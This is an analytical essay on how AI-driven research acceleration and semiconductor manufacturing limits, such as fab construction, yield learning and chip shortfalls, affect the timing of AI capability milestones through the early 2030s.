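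METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

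Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

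Experiments may explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. On this reading, Anthropic sped up partly because it could get chips, and a shortage would have slowed it.

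The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and looks similar, so it may be the same one-off change happening later. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. This explanation fits the public data well, but METR based its view mainly on non-public evidence.

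In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By the end of November, however, DeepMind's new head was attributing Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026).

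The two accounts may cover different months or be based on different standards, since AI can make a major contribution without speeding up the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while the later remark comes from an interview about a successful product.

None of this evidence measures progress on a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year while its research sped up, and Google explicitly credited extra compute for its progress. Given this evidence, AI assistance likely shortens the delay from a chip shortfall, but it is unclear whether progress would keep accelerating without new chips.

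Faster AI progress could make the delay much shorter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 20% loss of chips that didn't affect software progress would delay milestones by about five weeks. If doubling the pace of progress means 100-fold growth a year, the same loss would delay them by about two and a half weeks.

### Milestones before and after 2028

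A forecaster who expects a milestone in 2027 can largely ignore the yield curves of future processes. A fab that TSMC begins now would start volume production in 2029 or later. Even the N3 fab due to open in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 would contribute few accelerators before 2028, because chips take half a year to go from wafer to shipment. Most of the chips for 2027 will come from existing N5 and N3 lines, and some will be the first accelerators made on N2.

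Yield on those lines still matters, but a shortfall would have little time to build up. In the previous section's projections, cumulative sales of AI compute rise from about 54 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 110 million a year later. Cutting 2027 production by 20% would remove 11 or 12 million H100e, about a tenth of the total, and delay a milestone expected at the end of that year by less than two months.

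| Date of milestone | Main source of new chips | Assumed growth per year | Delay from a 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Existing N5 and N3 lines | About 2 times | Under 2 months, if the loss starts in January 2027 |
| 2028–2030 | Fabs now under construction, for N3 and N2 | 1.7–2.25 times | 3–5 months |
| Early 2030s | Fabs begun from 2027 onwards, for N2, A16 and A14 | 1.25–1.95 times | 4–12 months |

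The first row assumes a cut in production, and the other two assume that the whole stock of compute is 20% smaller. All three leave out any speedup in software progress.

The leading AI company might lose less than the world does, since it can outbid others for scarce chips. If world supply fell by 20% but the leader's share rose by a tenth, the leader would get only 12% fewer chips. It could also move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI wrote in its lead-time essay that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the total stock of chips slowed. Such measures help most with near-term milestones, because a company can reassign its chips only once.

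Later milestones are more vulnerable to shortfalls in both capacity and yield. If accelerators again follow phone chips by about two years, yields on A14, due in late 2028, would start to affect AI compute around 2030. If growth has slowed by then, each lost chip will also cause a longer delay.

The length of the delay depends on how fast compute is growing, and forecasters disagree about that rate. In METR's model, compute is still growing about 1.95 times a year in 2032, so a 20% loss would delay milestones by four months. At Europe 2031's rate of 1.25 times a year, the delay would be a year. But Europe 2031 measures growth in gigawatts, which leaves out efficiency gains. Adding Dean's 35% annual improvement in chips as a rough allowance for those gains shortens the delay to five months.

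The dispute over software affects which of these dates matter. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case, every important milestone would arrive before a fab started today could produce chips, and the main question about chip supply would be who held the existing chips. If the acceleration fades because researchers run short of compute for experiments, the remaining milestones move towards the 2030s, when new fabs and their yields have the most influence.

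## Whether AI can speed up yield learning and fab construction

Milestones in the early 2030s depend partly on fabs that companies have not yet started, and AI may help build and run them. If AI makes yields rise faster or fabs open sooner, forecasts based on past manufacturing speeds will underestimate chip supply. The size of the effect depends on how much of the work is thinking, which AI can speed up directly, and how much is processing wafers and installing machines.

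### Thinking time and physical time

Each cycle of yield learning combines thinking (diagnosis, experiment design and simulation) with physical work (tool changes, wafer processing and measurement). Suppose the thinking takes 3 weeks and the physical work takes 9. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, a cycle would shrink from 12 weeks to 9, so learning would be at most 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 times as fast.

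Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives a general formula for hardware projects that proceed in stages. For the two stages here it becomes:

new cycle time ÷ old cycle time = h + w_thinking ÷ s_thinking + w_physical ÷ s_physical

Each w is a stage's share of the original cycle time, and each s is the factor by which that stage speeds up. The term h is added time, such as for checking the AI's proposals, as a share of the original cycle time. If thinking becomes ten times as fast and nothing else changes, learning is 1.29 times as fast. Adding checks that take 3% of the original cycle time lowers that to 1.24.

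The ceiling may be lower still for a full run on an advanced process. Analysing a failure takes experts days to weeks, according to *SemiFA* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes failure reports from inspection images. If a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and the analysis takes one to three weeks, eliminating the analysis would make the cycle only 5 to 21% faster. AI can help more with short test sequences that cover a few layers. If processing takes two weeks and analysis takes one, eliminating the analysis would make learning 1.5 times as fast.

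Physical time can shrink too, because wafers spend much of it waiting. Some machines process a batch of 25 wafers together, but a lithography machine takes them one at a time while the others wait. Tom's Hardware reports that Atsuyoshi Koike of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time at every step, which would shorten the cycle but use the machines less efficiently. Samsung's memory fabs cut their cycle time by more than half, mainly through better scheduling, two decades before today's AI. In the 12-week example, halving the physical time would make learning 1.6 times as fast even if engineers thought no faster. AI could therefore speed up yield learning more by scheduling wafers than by diagnosing faults.

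A 5 to 10% cut in cycle time can save a fab tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026). Fabs already have a strong reason to look for such gains, so the easiest ones may be gone.

### Learning more from each wafer

AI could also make each experiment more informative, for example by sorting defects by type. At a D0 of 0.1, engineers need more than 1,100 wafers in each group to confirm a fix that removes 1% of all fatal defects. Suppose the fix halves one type of defect that makes up 2% of the total. If an AI inspection system identifies that type reliably, engineers only need to see its count fall from about 1.4 to 0.7 per wafer, which takes about 17 wafers in each group. However, the system cannot sort defects that the inspection machines fail to detect.

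Running experiments in parallel helps when the problems are independent. If engineers can see 12 faults at the start and test four fixes in each cycle, they can fix them all in three cycles instead of 12. If each fault stays hidden until they have fixed the one before, they need 12 cycles however many experiments they run at once. Parallel experiments also use more wafers that would otherwise go to customers.

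The table combines these gains. Its last column shows how many more chips the hypothetical company described earlier would make over two years if yield climbed faster. The company starts a new generation every two years, and without the speedup its yield climbs from 60 to 90% in the first year.

| Change to the 12-week cycle | Weeks per cycle | Speed of learning | Extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking ten times as fast | 9.3 | 1.29 times | 2.0% |
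| Instant thinking | 9 | 1.33 times | 2.3% |
| Physical time halved | 7.5 | 1.6 times | 3.4% |
| Instant thinking, each cycle twice as informative | 9 | 2.67 times | 5.7% |
| Instant thinking, physical time halved, each cycle twice as informative | 4.5 | 5.33 times | 7.4% |

Even a large gain in learning speed adds few chips, because yield soon reaches its ceiling. When AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 5.7% more chips equals about three weeks of growth. Faster learning would add more chips if AI also sped up chip design. With a new generation every year, yield would rise all year, and learning 2.67 times as fast would add 12.5% to output. Faster learning could also let a manufacturer launch a new process sooner.

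### What AI has done in chipmaking so far

The largest measured gains are in computation. Before making a mask, engineers calculate how to distort its pattern so that the right shape prints on the wafer. In 2024 Nvidia reported that its software made these calculations 45 to nearly 60 times as fast in tests with TSMC, and that 350 H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems. Most of that gain comes from moving the work to GPUs, so it is better evidence that GPUs speed up chipmaking than that AI does.

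Wang points out that faster mask calculations do not move wafers through the fab any faster. If the calculation takes two weeks and fabrication takes 16, making the calculation 60 times faster shortens the total time by about 11%.

Language models can also improve the settings for these calculations. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent process manuals, layout tools, commercial lithography software and a record of its earlier attempts. In ten trials per case, it reduced the largest gap between printed and intended edges from an average of 18.3 nanometres to 5.4 on a transistor-gate layer, and from 22.1 to 15.7 on a wiring layer. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning settings, reached 17.9 and 21.8. A simpler agent with the same editing actions reached 17.3 and 19.6, so most of the improvement came from the additional tools and memory.

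Li and colleagues measured these errors in simulation, using layouts from a 45-nanometre design kit, so the results do not show how many more chips would work on N3. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) also tests AI on a simulated machine rather than a real one, in this case a reactor for atomic layer deposition, a method of growing very thin films.

Results from working fabs are more modest. TSMC said at its 2026 symposium that AI had cut the time needed to validate new tools and bring them to volume production by more than 20%. The company also uses AI to decide when to clean processing chambers, which avoids unnecessary downtime. Nvidia (2026) reports that TSMC uses its vision software to find nanometre-scale defects, with less image relabelling and retraining.

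Wang cites an industry analysis that associates AI with 3 to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. If a whole fab gained that much, the increase would equal about two months of TSMC's expansion of N3 and N5. But speeding up a machine that is not the bottleneck doesn't increase the fab's output.

AI could also shorten testing. A study at the chipmaker NXP proposed dropping 42 to 74% of the test items for some devices. The share of testing time saved may be smaller, since some tests take longer than others. Wang also warns that cheaper testing can discard information engineers need to improve yield.

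### The case for fast hardware feedback

The gains from AI are small today but could become large once AI can do most of the work. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguish two hardware feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more of the machines inside them. Chip technology can improve sooner because existing fabs can make new designs, although the first chips of a new design still take about half a year to ship after production starts.

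Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a second factory can produce as much as the first, whereas software improvements get harder to find. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Later, machines would build more machines without human help, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility of output eventually doubling every week.

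Binder (2026) estimates slower growth in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using standard data on US industry to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. TSMC's N3 and N5 capacity is growing 25% a year, which doubles it in about three years. If wafer capacity doubled every year and chips continued to improve by 35% a year, computing power would grow 2.7-fold a year, close to its recent rate of 2.5-fold. Such an industrial explosion would therefore prevent the expected slowdown in chip supply, but supply would not grow much faster than it does now. A tenfold increase in compute would take 2.3 years, compared with 4.3 years at 1.7-fold annual growth.

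The AI Futures Project's model leaves out both loops, but the project's forecasters adjust for them by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland raised the model's probability that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason for the larger change was the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. He has not given a separate figure for chips.

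Lifland kept an adjustment for these factors in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). His colleague Brendan Halstead thought including them would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". Halstead gave equal probability to four options for the time from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts: a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap. This alone halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years.

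At today's speeds, if TSMC started building a fab when an Automated Coder arrived, the fab would take three to five years to reach full output. Hardware feedback can therefore have a large effect within three years only if it comes from better chip designs and more productive existing fabs, or if companies learn to build fabs much faster. Lifland's small adjustment at one year is consistent with these delays.

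### The argument from semiconductor history

For decades, engineers have used computers built with one generation of chips to design the next, simulate its transistors and prepare its masks. The industry grew faster than the world economy for much of that time, but growth did not become explosive. The tools improved, but design and manufacturing problems became harder, and new processes needed more steps and more expensive machines.

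One reply is that faster computers made engineers more productive but could not replace them, so research grew only as fast as companies could hire. If AI can do that research, better chips will add AI researchers directly, and past growth is a poor guide to future growth.

That reply is more convincing for chip design than for chip production. A company can copy a finished design for almost nothing, but a fab also needs highly specialised machines. A car factory cannot switch to making mirrors for EUV lithography, however good its engineers are. Past spending on hardware research paid for test wafers and equipment as well as researchers, so adding only AI labour would probably achieve less than Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research implies.

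In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, capacity for advanced chips would grow 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. After three years, the industry would have 8 to 11% more capacity than it would without such AI.

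The engineer calls this estimate a guess. The 14% baseline covers all processes at 7 nanometres and below worldwide, and TSMC is already expanding N3 and N5 faster than the engineer predicts for the whole industry in the AI scenario.

### How far simulation can replace wafers

The Samsung engineer doubts that any simulation could make test wafers unnecessary. A changed setting at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, and some faults don't show up in the fab's sensor data. Others appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. A simulator cannot include a type of defect that nobody has discovered yet. The engineer would become much more optimistic about AI if a simulation could predict yields accurately without physical runs.

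Simulation can speed up learning well before it reaches that standard by filtering out bad fixes. If one proposed fix in ten works, a fab has to test ten on average to find a good one. A simulator that rejects 80% of the bad fixes and none of the good ones reduces this to 2.8 tests. If it also wrongly rejects half of the good fixes, the fab needs 4.6 tests, still less than half the original ten. Filtering works best for lithography, where engineers understand the optics well, and worst for interactions among hundreds of steps.

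### How quickly companies could build

Some construction times are hard to shorten. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment must run for weeks or months before hidden faults appear. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

These times add up to roughly a year, well below the two to three years TSMC needs to build and equip a fab. The engineer also gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for EUV machines, so final assembly takes up less than half of the wait. Toolmakers first need parts from specialised suppliers, which may have to expand too. AI could reduce some of the delay through better planning, but planning cannot remove delays caused by a lack of capacity to make the parts.

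Even TSMC's reported gain in tool validation could save more time than faster yield learning. If a 20% saving applied to the whole 18 months that its second Arizona fab needs to install and qualify tools, the fab would open almost four months sooner. Milestones that depend on new fabs could then move up by as much, compared with about three weeks if yield learning were 2.67 times as fast.

Robots could eventually speed up the building work too. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* (2026) predicts that they will accelerate factory construction only after companies have deployed many capable ones. The Samsung engineer thinks robots would have little to do inside a leading fab, which already runs automatically except for maintenance and repairs. The engineer also thinks they would need months of testing before chipmakers trusted them with expensive machines.

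### Whether AI can carry know-how between fabs

New fabs also need experienced people. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that manufacturers could supply enough chips for more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That limit would matter only if computing capacity expanded extremely fast. The AI chips installed at the start of 2026 could perform about 4.5 × 10^29 operations a year. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold annually, the total by the end of 2034 would be about 2 × 10^33, or about 1/500 of that limit.

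AI could ease the shortage if it learned what experienced engineers know, because a company can copy an AI system to every fab at once. In the Berkeley surveys of the 1990s, yields on older processes improved more slowly when engineers moved to a new one. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's largest sites share standard recipes, tool settings and measurements, so a system trained at one site would have similar equipment and data to work with at the others.

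An AI system would still have to learn the quirks of individual machines, and it could pass on only the knowledge that appears in a fab's records. Secrecy would also limit how widely the benefits spread. An AI trained on TSMC's data could help a new TSMC fab from its first day, but Samsung and Intel would have to train their own systems on data from their own fabs, which have had more trouble with yields.
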